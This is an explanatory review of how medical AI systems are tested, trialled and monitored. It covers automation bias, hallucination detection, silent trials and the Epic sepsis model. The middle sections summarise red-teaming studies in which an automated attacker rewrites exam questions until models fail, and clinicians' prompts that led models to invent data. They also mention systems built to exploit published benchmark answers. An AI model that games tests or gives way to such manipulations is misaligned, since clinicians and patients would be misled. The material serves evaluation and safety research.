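*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial of 72 doctors trained to use AI. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's usual accuracy on benchmarks, along with a confidence rating and a coloured signal for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings.

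According to the trial's registration, reproduced on Syfrah, a red signal meant that the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and orange meant it was at or above that level but below 100%. Green meant it was 100%, though the usual warnings still appeared. Doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

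This is the most direct evidence that a display can reduce automation bias, but the test favoured the signals. The researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. When models share a mistake, as can happen with outdated advice, the signal could turn green.

The system can also withhold a prediction when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led to more missed cases. A hospital that uses this approach should therefore make sure clinicians don't mistake a withheld prediction for a normal result.

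### Who should answer for the errors?

In 2024, the US Federation of State Medical Boards wrote that a physician who uses AI "should be held accountable for any harms that occur". Ashoo quotes this policy and questions whether it is still realistic. The Federation accepts that doctors may be unable to explain how a system reached its recommendation, but still expects them to justify their decisions.

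There are good reasons to hold doctors responsible. They can examine the patient, ask questions and refuse the advice, and accountability may make them more careful. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggests that users who feel accountable for their own decisions are less prone to automation bias.

But accountability cannot help a doctor detect an error that is invisible in a single case. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had independently evaluated it. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not have calculated either figure. For the same reason, doctors using a cost-based score could not have seen that it underestimated the needs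 of Black patients.

Even when a doctor could find an error, checking for it may defeat the purpose of the software. Ashoo asks why a doctor would use AI at all if checking its recommendation means reading the studies and working out the answer independently. A doctor may also be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one, as Sánchez explains.

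In a September 2026 article cited by Sánchez, Sokol reports that the body handling negligence claims against the NHS in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to give a reason other than that the system produced it. These records would help distinguish a considered mistake from automatic approval, although keeping them adds to the doctor's work.

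Responsibility should depend on who had a realistic chance of finding the error. A doctor who prescribes a recommended drug despite an allergy listed in the patient's notes should answer for it. Developers and hospitals should answer for failures that appear only across thousands of patients, because only they have the data to find them. If a hospital gives doctors two minutes to review a note that takes ten minutes to check, it should share responsibility for the errors they miss.

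## Testing a model before it is released

A developer can run a model on hundreds of cases with known answers, and so find errors that a clinician reviewing one patient at a time would miss. No single test covers every failure:

| Failure | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|
| False structure in a reconstructed scan | Compare the image with a complete scan of the same patient, for example with sFRC |
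| Finding reported from an image that does not show it | Remove the image, or erase only the finding |
| Invented fact in an answer | Ask the question several times, or check each claim against a source |
| Unsupported statement in a note | Check each claim against the patient's record |
| Missing advice | Compare the answer with a list of actions that specialists consider necessary |
| Advice that depends on race, sex or income | Change that one detail (a counterfactual test) |
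| Biased label | Compare how ill patients with equal scores really are |
| Outdated or local habits | Ask about withdrawn drugs and changed guidelines, and use cases from other hospitals |
| Agreement with a user's mistake | Add a wrong suggestion to some questions and a right one to others |
| Errors that clinicians accept | Plant errors in the advice and measure clinicians' decisions |

The table leaves out predictions that change later records, because that failure begins only when doctors act on the model.

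### Asking the same question several times

A model that is guessing often changes its answer when it gets the same question again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of sotorasib, a cancer drug. Asked repeatedly for the drug's target, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (G12D). Semantic entropy measures this variation as follows:

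1. Ask the question several times, with the model's randomness setting high enough for its answers to vary.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" belong together, although the words differ.
3. Calculate the share of answers in each group, *p*ᵢ, and combine the shares:

   entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₁₀ *p*ᵢ

The result is zero when every answer means the same thing, and rises as the answers spread over more groups. With 15 answers to a question about a chest X-ray, it could come out like this:

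| Answers | Entropy | Decision with a cut-off of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 pneumonia | 0 | Answer |
| 12 pneumonia, 2 heart failure, 1 normal | 0.27 | Answer |
| 9 pneumonia, 4 heart failure, 2 normal | 0.40 | Withhold |
| 15 different diagnoses | 1.18 | Withhold |

Farquhar's group tested six open models of the time on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79, meaning a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one about 79% of the time. The other methods they tried scored about 0.7.

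*Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 706 questions about medical images. GPT-4o answered 51.7% of them correctly. After the researchers discarded every question with an entropy above 0.3, it answered 76.3% of the remaining 334 correctly. The check cost about $0.72 per question, mostly for comparing the 15 answers with one another.

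Most of that gain came from discarding the hard questions. Of the 334 that remained, 294 asked only about the type of scan, the plane or the organ shown. The full set also contained 331 questions about an abnormality or a diagnosis. GPT-4o would have answered just 40 of these and got 18 right. GPT-4.1 did worse on the 125 abnormality questions in one dataset, where it still answered 31 and got only three right. A radiologist using this filter would get reliable answers mainly about scan type, plane and organ, which radiologists do not need to ask about.

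Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, found an even weaker signal when they tested 12 vision-language models on 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images. The AUC for semantic entropy ranged from 0.51 to 0.66. The probability that a model assigned to its chosen option usually worked better, and it requires only one answer. Every method they tried tended to be least reliable on the kinds of image where the model was least accurate.

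The researchers also replaced the correct option with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell sharply, but the models' measured uncertainty hardly rose. A hospital that relied on uncertainty to send difficult cases to a doctor would have missed most of these new errors. The uncertainty scores from the original questions were more useful because they helped predict which questions the models would get wrong after the change.

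### Errors that repeat every time

Farquhar and colleagues noted in 2024 that semantic entropy cannot detect errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from training data. How much this matters depends on how often models repeat the same mistakes.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured how often a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and drew eight answers to each question in MedQA, a benchmark in the style of the US medical licensing exam. All eight agreed on 746 questions, or 59% of the benchmark, and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Larger models should make fewer such errors, but the entropy of the answers would still be zero in each case.

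The same thing happens outside medicine. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested four models on tasks such as summarising financial texts and reading cheques. When a model hallucinated, all its sampled answers had the same meaning in 39–99% of cases, depending on the task. For GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, standard semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.48–0.62, little better than guessing.

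This test is even less suited to finding amplified habits, because a model that has learned one hospital's favourite treatment, or a drug that has since left the market, may recommend it every time. A steady answer also does not mean that doctors agree. The models that Chandak and colleagues tested usually repeated one choice even when physicians were divided.

Wang and colleagues tried to break up false agreement by searching for evidence against the unanimous answer and then asking the model again. Wrong answers changed 14.0–26.5% of the time and right ones 3.3–5.5%, so a changed answer is some evidence that the original was wrong. They combined this challenge with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another. The resulting system answered only 55.3% of the unanimous MedQA questions, and its error rate on those was 9.0%, about a third lower than the 13.4% for answering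 them all.

### Checking each claim

A more direct test splits a note or an answer into single claims, finds the relevant passage of evidence for each one, and judges whether the passage supports it. "She takes 5 mg of ramipril for high blood pressure" contains at least three claims (the drug, the dose and the reason), and any of them could be false.

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) built VeriFact to check hospital summaries against the patient's own record. It searches the record for passages relevant to each claim, then uses a language model to judge whether they support it. On the summaries of 100 patients, its verdicts matched those that clinicians had agreed on up to 92.7% of the time, while the best agreement between individual clinicians was 88.5%. Even at 92.7%, a summary with 30 claims would have about two verdicts that differed from the clinicians'.

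SourceCheckup, by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), checks whether the sources a model cites support its claims. The cited sources did not support about 30% of the statements by GPT-4o with web search, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

Farquhar and colleagues also adapted semantic entropy to long texts that have no source to check against. They split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and asked GPT-4 those questions again. They treated a claim as suspect if the new answers varied. Like the original method, this one misses errors that the model repeats.

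Claim checking depends on accurate evidence. The false diabetes diagnosis in the London patient's record would have passed a check against that record, and a cited guideline may be out of date. Checkers can also make mistakes, as the cardiology checker that Masimov and colleagues examined did when it flagged 235 claims that agreed with the guideline. Claim checking misses omissions because it examines only what the text contains.

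### Answering only from approved sources

In retrieval-augmented generation, the software first searches a chosen collection, such as national guidelines, and the model then writes its answer from the passages found. If the search finds nothing relevant, the system can abstain. Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, reviewed 44 studies published up to April 2025 and reported that retrieval reduced hallucinations by 30–50%. They did not pool the results because the studies differed too much in design and measurement, so that range is only a rough guide.

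In February 2025 the UK's regulator of medical devices, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), held a workshop on hallucinations. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* describes a case study of SmartGuideline, a tool from the company AutoMedica. It answers clinicians' questions from the guidelines of England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence and related material, cites its sources, and declines if they do not contain the answer. People reviewed all the answers by hand:

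| | SmartGuideline | GPT-4o without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 333 | 80 |
| Major hallucinations | 0 | 6 (7.5%) |
| Omissions | 35 (10.5%) | 0 |

A major hallucination was one that could have affected a clinical decision. An omission was a response in which SmartGuideline reported lacking information that was in its collection. The developers' strict limits to prevent hallucinations probably caused these refusals, and the developers later reduced those limits.

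A refusal of this kind is safer than a gap in a treatment plan, because the doctor knows to look elsewhere. It can still mislead a doctor who takes it to mean that the guidelines don't cover the problem. Some workshop participants argued that missing information can do as much harm as false information, or more. They compared balancing these two risks to setting a diagnostic test's threshold.

The participants also worried about true answers that come from the model's general knowledge instead of the approved collection. A test that checks only whether answers are true would miss this fault. A developer can test for it by asking questions that the collection does not cover and counting every substantive answer as a failure.

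Asking about invented diseases is a good way to test whether a model declines to answer when it should. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) describes a urology tool whose testers asked it about "Aadhises", a disease they had made up. The tool declined to answer, but one fake disease is too little evidence to establish how reliably it would do so.

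### What zero errors in 333 tests proves

A count of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. If a tool hallucinates with probability *p* on each question, and the questions are independent, the chance of seeing no hallucination in *n* questions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

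The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. For SmartGuideline, it gives 3/333, or about 0.9%. At that rate, a tool answering 1,000 questions a day would produce nine major hallucinations daily.

| Tests without an error | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 333 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single major hallucination in the 333 tests would have raised the limit to about 1.4%. The limit is higher for any smaller group of questions. If 20 of the 333 had concerned children, finding no major hallucinations in those 20 would put the limit for that group at about 14%. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones clinicians will ask. Repeating a question, or asking only those that the guidelines answer plainly, increases *n* but provides little more evidence.

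The comparison with GPT-4o is more reliable. GPT-4o's six errors in 80 tests are compatible with a true rate of about 3–16%, and even a tool with a 3% rate would almost never complete 333 tests without an error, as SmartGuideline did. If both systems were given similar questions, SmartGuideline hallucinated less.

### Counting what the model leaves out

To find omissions, testers need to know what a complete answer contains. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which its researchers revised in 2026, supplies this for 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. The test works as follows:

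1. Eight language models suggest good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. Physicians remove duplicates, leaving 4,249 actions.
2. Three physicians rate every action from 1 to 9. A model should recommend actions rated 7 or more and avoid those rated 3 or less.
3. The tested model writes a plan for the case.
4. An AI grader matches the plan to the list and counts harmful actions and missing ones. An error is severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating.

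Each case also has ten variants with added details that should not change the advice, which brings the total to 1,100 tasks.

Across 20 language models and four commercial tools that use retrieval, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The retrieval tools did better than the general models. Recommending nothing would have been severely harmful in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems.

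The remaining severe errors could be just as serious. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immune therapy. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the next dose more slowly, after preventive drugs.

The 24.6% describes what could happen if a doctor followed the plan exactly and did nothing else, not how often patients were actually injured. The grader was also strict, often counting an action as missing when the plan only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up that a doctor might arrange without advice. The ratings came mainly from specialists at academic hospitals, so some of the care listed as necessary may reflect their habits.

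The researchers also gave cases to 101 physicians. Those with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those using conventional resources, but they often left out good recommendations that the model had made. If they had included all of them, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model's. A developer who tests only the model therefore cannot learn how much of its advice will reach patients.

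Other benchmarks define harm differently and get very different rates. *WHBench* (2026) tested 22 models on women's health and counted an answer as harmful if it contained an unsafe statement or omission. By that standard, 12.8% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers were harmful, compared with 90.8% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Most models recognised emergencies, but their scores for recognising reasons not to give a treatment ranged from 18.4% to 94.3%.

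An average score can also hide one weak area. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 is the worst. GPT-5.2 scored 4 in one scenario about harm reduction, where the other five models scored 1 or 2, but it scored 0 in many of the other scenarios.

### Changing a case until the model fails

Red-teaming means deliberately looking for inputs that make a system fail. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) automated this with an AI attacker. They tested models mostly from 2025, including o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they took 100 MedQA questions it had answered correctly. The attacker altered each question for up to five rounds, using the model's replies to choose the next change. It could add an irrelevant story, a misleading hint, an impossible measurement or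 more wrong options, or reverse the question to ask which treatment was *not* suitable.

The median model ended up with a wrong answer on 94% of the questions it had originally got right. The most robust, o4-mini, failed on 69%. Reversing the question was the most effective single change, and worked 60% of the time on average. The researchers also altered open-ended health cases for the six models that had done best on them, and each model failed more than 70% of the time.

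These figures depend on the number of attempts. If each alteration caused a model to fail 43% of the time, five independent alterations would cause at least one failure in 94% of cases (1 − 0.57⁵). Most of the models failed within three rounds, so their failure rate per attempt was probably higher. A patient's notes may well contain an irrelevant story or a mistyped blood pressure, but nobody keeps altering them until the model makes a mistake. The 94% is therefore not an estimate of the error rate in a clinic, but developers can use the list of failed cases to learn what kinds of change a model can't handle.

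The study's results on bias need the same caution. Adding one sentence, such as an appeal to authority or to a recent case, changed 81.1% of recommendations. Changing the patient's identity changed 24.0%, but the attacker picked whichever identity it judged most likely to work, so this figure isn't comparable with results from audits that try every label on every case.

### Clinicians asking in good faith

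Most clinicians are not trying to make a model fail. Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare*, report a workshop from August 2024 that looked for errors in ordinary use. Its 46 participants, 18 of them with a clinical background, spent about two hours asking four models of the time the kind of questions they would ask at work. They found 32 prompts that led to potentially harmful answers, including these:

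- **An invented score:** A user asked which of two patients should get a liver transplant, but gave a severity score for only one. Llama 3 assumed that the other patient's score was lower and used that to decide.
- **An imaginary improvement:** A user uploaded the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelled "before" and "after" surgery. GPT-4o described a much straighter spine in the second.
- **A role that decided the answer:** A user told GPT-4o to act as a joint-replacement surgeon and described a woman whose pain probably came from a nerve or an inflamed bursa. It recommended a new knee.

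Automated tests might not have included any of these, because each one depends on knowing how a clinician would phrase a request. The workshop did not record how many good answers the models gave, so its results cannot show how common the bad ones were. When the organisers repeated the prompts two to four months later, many of the errors did not recur, sometimes on the same model. A fixed list of past failures is a useful check on a new version, but passing it may mean only that the model now fails on different wording.

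### Why exam scores predict so little

The models that Pan and colleagues attacked had a median MedQA score of 86% before any alterations. Physicians wrote the open-ended cases and their marking criteria, and the best model scored only 42% on them. GPT-4o ranked much lower on these cases than on MedQA, and MedGemma ranked higher.

Pan and colleagues suspect that developers tune models to well-known exams and that models memorise the material. The NOHARM researchers showed that this can inflate a score. They published 30% of their cases and built two systems that exploited the published answers. Both did almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. But none of the ordinary models they tested showed that pattern, so memorisation is not the only explanation.

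A multiple-choice exam is also less demanding because it lists the options, includes a right answer and requires only one choice. A model can pick the correct drug from five without noting that the patient needs a kidney test first, so the exam cannot detect the kind of omission that made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM. The exam also counts every wrong answer equally, so two models with the same score may differ greatly in how dangerous their mistakes are.

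### When an AI grades the tests

Most of these tests produce too much text for physicians to read, so researchers increasingly use another language model to grade it. The NOHARM researchers checked their grader against 1,410 judgements by three physicians. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the grader and the physicians was 0.804, and agreement among the physicians was 0.784. The researchers also repeated the grading with models from other companies, in case a grader gave higher marks to its own maker's style. Graders from Anthropic and Google still gave their highest marks to OpenAI's models.

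That grader had a list of actions written in advance. Finding hallucinations without such a list is harder. Pan and colleagues combined GPT-4o and o3 into a detector and tried it on 260 answers, about half of which contained a hallucination. It caught 83.2% of the answers with hallucinations and, judging from its other results, cleared about 79% of the rest.

When hallucinations are rare, false alarms would swamp the real ones, as they do with a test for a rare disease. If a model hallucinated in 20 of 1,000 answers, the detector would flag about 222 answers, a rate of 22.2% instead of 2%. Researchers can correct for this if they know the detector's sensitivity and specificity:

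true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 79%, the formula corrects 22.2% back to 2%. If the researchers had estimated the specificity at 81%, it would give about 5%. A sample of 129 good answers can establish specificity only to within about seven percentage points, which is far too imprecise for this correction. Pan and colleagues applied such a correction to their margins of error, but it mattered less for them because they used prompts that had already made older models hallucinate. For a tool that rarely errs, there is no good substitute for having people review the answers, as they did for SmartGuideline.

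A grader may also share the faults of the model it marks. Pan and colleagues used GPT-4o and o3 as graders and also included them among the models they tested, so each helped to judge its own answers. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) proposes replacing physician graders with a jury of language models, which can outvote a member that makes a mistake alone but will still miss mistakes that all its members share.

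## Trial runs and checks inside the hospital

A model can pass every test before release and still fail in the hospital that installs it. The patients may be sicker, a scanner may save its images differently, or staff may enter information hours after the model needs it. *Development of a machine learning model* reports this last problem at a UK hospital trust that wanted to predict demand for intensive care beds. Details from preoperative assessments were less complete in live data than in old records, apparently because they reached the database later. A model that relied on these details lost more accuracy in live use than one that did not.

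### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems' electronic record software covers about half of US patients. In 2018, the company released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 20 minutes. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* says that Epic developed the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that hospitals could install it without FDA review.

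In a 2021 study, researchers led by Andrew Wong at the University of Michigan found that Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. The study covered 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported.

MedCity News (2021) reported that the model nevertheless raised alerts in about 7,000 hospital stays, nearly a fifth of the total. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. These were the patients an alert was most likely to help, and doctors would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one.

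Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement was over how to define sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes. Billing codes are a poor guide to when sepsis began, so a test that uses them can give the model credit for predictions it made after treatment had started.

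University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment. One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so its predictions partly reflected what doctors already suspected. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

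Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The first was a regression formula with the same coefficients at every hospital. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the second combines many decision trees, which Epic's software trains on each hospital's own records. The second version also uses an international definition of sepsis that requires both a suspected infection and organ dysfunction.

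Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC was higher than the old version's at every site (0.82–0.92 compared with 0.65–0.84). For the table, the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

| Health system | AUC | Score that triggers an alert | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
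|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

A threshold from one hospital can therefore fail at another. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The last column counts patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, when the model gives no reliable score. With these patients included, the Michigan threshold catches about 42% of sepsis cases (0.6 × 0.70).

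Most alerts were still false. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version, and 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second.

### A silent trial, step by step

A hospital can find many of these problems with a silent trial, which runs a system on live patients while hiding its output from the clinicians treating them. It works as follows:

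1. Connect the model to live data and leave the model unchanged throughout. Record when each input arrives and how often one is missing.
2. Store the output where the treating clinicians cannot see it.
3. Before the first patient, write down which results would justify using the model and which would stop the trial.
4. Compare the output with what happened to the patients.
5. Ask other clinicians to review the cases where the model and the treating team disagreed.
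6. Repeat the comparison for each group of patients, such as women, children or people who need an interpreter.

The live connection also tests whether predictions arrive early enough to act on. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running silent trials in pathology, lists this among the things to measure.

The rules in the third step should contain numbers. A hospital might require the model to catch 90% of cases with no more than ten alerts per ward each day, and stop the trial if a key input is missing for more than one patient in 20. A team that sets its threshold after seeing the results can usually find one that looks good. The length of the trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts, according to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*. A trial of a model that predicts death within six months needs at least six months of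 follow-up after the last patient enters.

Checking disagreements between AI and human reviewers matters because the human may be wrong. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI extracted hospital quality measures from patient records. The human reviewer was wrong in nearly half of the disagreements, so counting them all as AI errors would have nearly doubled the AI's apparent error rate.

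Reviewers can often check a language model's output against the patient's notes without waiting for an outcome. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a three-month silent trial in 2025 on 884 notes. The AI looked for side effects of cancer drugs that act on the immune system. It matched human reviewers on the severity of the side effects in 62% of notes and on their cause in 87%. Overall, it did worse than in earlier tests on old records, and the researchers attributed the drop to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of patients.

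### The kidney model that flagged everyone

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. The model had an AUC of 0.90 in the original test. In a silent trial at a Toronto children's hospital in 2020, its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, and it classed every kidney as blocked.

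The new patients were younger, and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The researchers then noticed that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUC to about 0.85. Doctors would have seen no meaningful difference between the two formats. An ordinary test on held-out images could not have revealed the fault, because those images were JPEGs too.

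The researchers retrained the model and ran a second silent trial, in which its AUC was 0.91. It detected 97% of blocked kidneys and correctly cleared 54% of the others. Because only 75 of the 711 kidney examinations showed a blockage, about four in five of its alarms would still have been false. Whether that is acceptable depends on which test follows an alarm. An extra ultrasound does little harm, but some other tests involve radiation or a catheter.

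*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* suggests that checks this thorough are uncommon. It found 75 silent evaluations published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported the AUC and similar measures, but far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians had established on site. Published trials probably also understate how often tools fail, because a hospital that drops a tool has little reason to write a paper about it.

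Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that no formal guidelines exist for running silent trials. An international project called CANAIRI is writing some, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory.

### How many patients a trial needs

By the rule of three, a hospital must see no failures in about 300 patients to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100. If one failure occurs, it needs about 475 patients. To include 300 patients from a group that makes up 5% of admissions, it needs about 6,000 admissions (300/0.05).

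The numbers are much larger if the failure is a missed disease, because a disease can be missed only in patients who have it. About 3.3% of the encounters that Wong and colleagues studied involved sepsis. At that rate, a hospital would need about 9,100 encounters to see 300 cases. To see 300 cases in a group that makes up 5% of patients and has the same rate of sepsis, it would need about 182,000.

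A model can look safe for a small group by chance. Kwong and colleagues found that their repaired model caught more than 90% of blocked kidneys in every group they could assess, and took this as support for its safety. It caught 100% in girls, but the trial included only six examinations of girls with a blockage. Catching all six is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 39%. The six examinations may have come from fewer than six girls, since the 75 examinations that showed a blockage came from only 28 children.

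Hospitals can pool results to get larger samples, but pooling can hide a fault at one site, such as the wrong file format. A sensible compromise is to check the data connection and alert rate at every hospital and pool results only for rare groups and rare errors.

### Showing the output to clinicians

A silent trial cannot show how clinicians will react, because they never see the output. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends following the silent phase with a small pilot that records how clinicians use the model and why they overrule it. The next stage compares outcomes between patients treated with the model and similar patients treated without it. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a heart-imaging model that first ran silently, then displayed its output, and then entered monitored use.

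If doctors in a pilot rarely edit the notes that a language model drafts, the notes may be accurate or the doctors may not be reading them closely. Having someone else check a random sample of approved notes against the recordings would show which.

When a hospital cannot assign the model to wards at random, Poursoltan and colleagues suggest alternatives, one of which is to compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold. Suppose an alert appears at a score of 35. Patients who score 34 and 36 are almost equally ill, but only those who score 36 trigger an alert. If they do clearly better, the alert probably helped. This comparison provides little evidence about patients with much higher scores, and it fails if doctors can see the score and act on it without an alert.

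Poursoltan and colleagues also distinguish software whose output a person approves before use from software that acts first and is reviewed later. They think prior approval may remain right for many uses, and they do not treat greater automation as the natural goal.

### Alarms for a model that is changing

A model that works on its first day can deteriorate without any change to its code. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. None kept the performance it had shown in validation. Calibration often worsened before the AUC did, so the systems still ranked patients well while their risk estimates became inaccurate. Missing inputs and delayed data gave earlier warning than patients' outcomes, which took time to reach the records. The study covered only four unnamed systems, so it cannot show how common such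 deterioration is.

Hospitals can set alarms for such signals without waiting for outcomes. Suppose a model normally flags 8% of 2,000 patients a week, or 160 people. If the number varied only by chance, it would fall between about 124 and 196 in 99.7% of weeks (160 plus or minus three standard deviations of 12). A count outside that range should prompt someone to check the data. The kidney model, which flagged everyone, would have set off the alarm almost immediately.

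Too many alarms can create the same problem as too many sepsis alerts. A hospital that tracks 20 independent signals with limits of two standard deviations will get at least one false alarm in about 61% of weeks. With limits of three standard deviations, the figure falls to about 5%, but smaller changes take longer to detect. The hospital must also investigate before it retrains the model, because treatment prompted by a useful model can make its predictions look wrong.

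Someone also needs the authority to switch the model off. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a May 2026 review of reviews, found that monitoring standards rarely specify which result should trigger action or who is responsible for taking it. It cites an analysis in which 84% of guidance frameworks covered planning but only 24% covered improvement after release.

### Checks after every update

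A new version may fix old errors and introduce others. With a language model, the hospital's own changes matter too. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends considering whether to validate the system again after any change to the model, its prompt, its sources or its permissions.

A hospital can check a new version efficiently by running it silently beside the old one. If the two disagree on 3% of 5,000 patients, clinicians need to review only those 150 cases to judge which version is better. This comparison misses errors that both versions make, so the hospital should also repeat its original tests. Wong and colleagues could not run both sepsis models silently because the hospitals already depended on alerts for patient care, so the new version sent the alerts while the old one ran in the background.

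### Reporting harm

Some failures are too rare for one hospital to recognise, so reports need to reach someone who can compare them. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their medical devices to the FDA. Pew notes that no central reporting is required for tools like Epic's sepsis model.

The Bandwidth's *Decoding Health AI* summarises a Reuters investigation of the TruDi system, which helps surgeons navigate during sinus operations. The FDA received seven reports of malfunctions in the roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI in 2021. Between then and November 2025, it received more than 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, including at least ten injuries. These reports do not establish that the AI was at fault, and they do not give a rate without the number of operations, but they give investigators a reason to look.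 Investigators would not have these reports for an exempt tool, because nobody has to report problems with it.

A useful error report includes the exact input, the software version, the output and what the clinician did next. Many errors found at the workshop that Balazadeh and colleagues described did not recur when the organisers repeated the prompts a few months later. A report containing only "the chatbot gave the wrong dose" may therefore be impossible to investigate.

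### What US law requires

The FDA's guidance of January 2026 determines which decision support escapes its device rules. Software must meet all four conditions in the 2016 law, and the main results are:

| Software | Position under the 2026 guidance |
|---|---|
| Analyses a scan or a signal such as an ECG | Medical device |
| Advises patients or their carers | Generally a medical device |
| Gives a clinician options and a basis they can review | Outside the device rules if it meets the other conditions |
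| Gives a clinician one recommendation because only one is appropriate | The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if it meets the other conditions |

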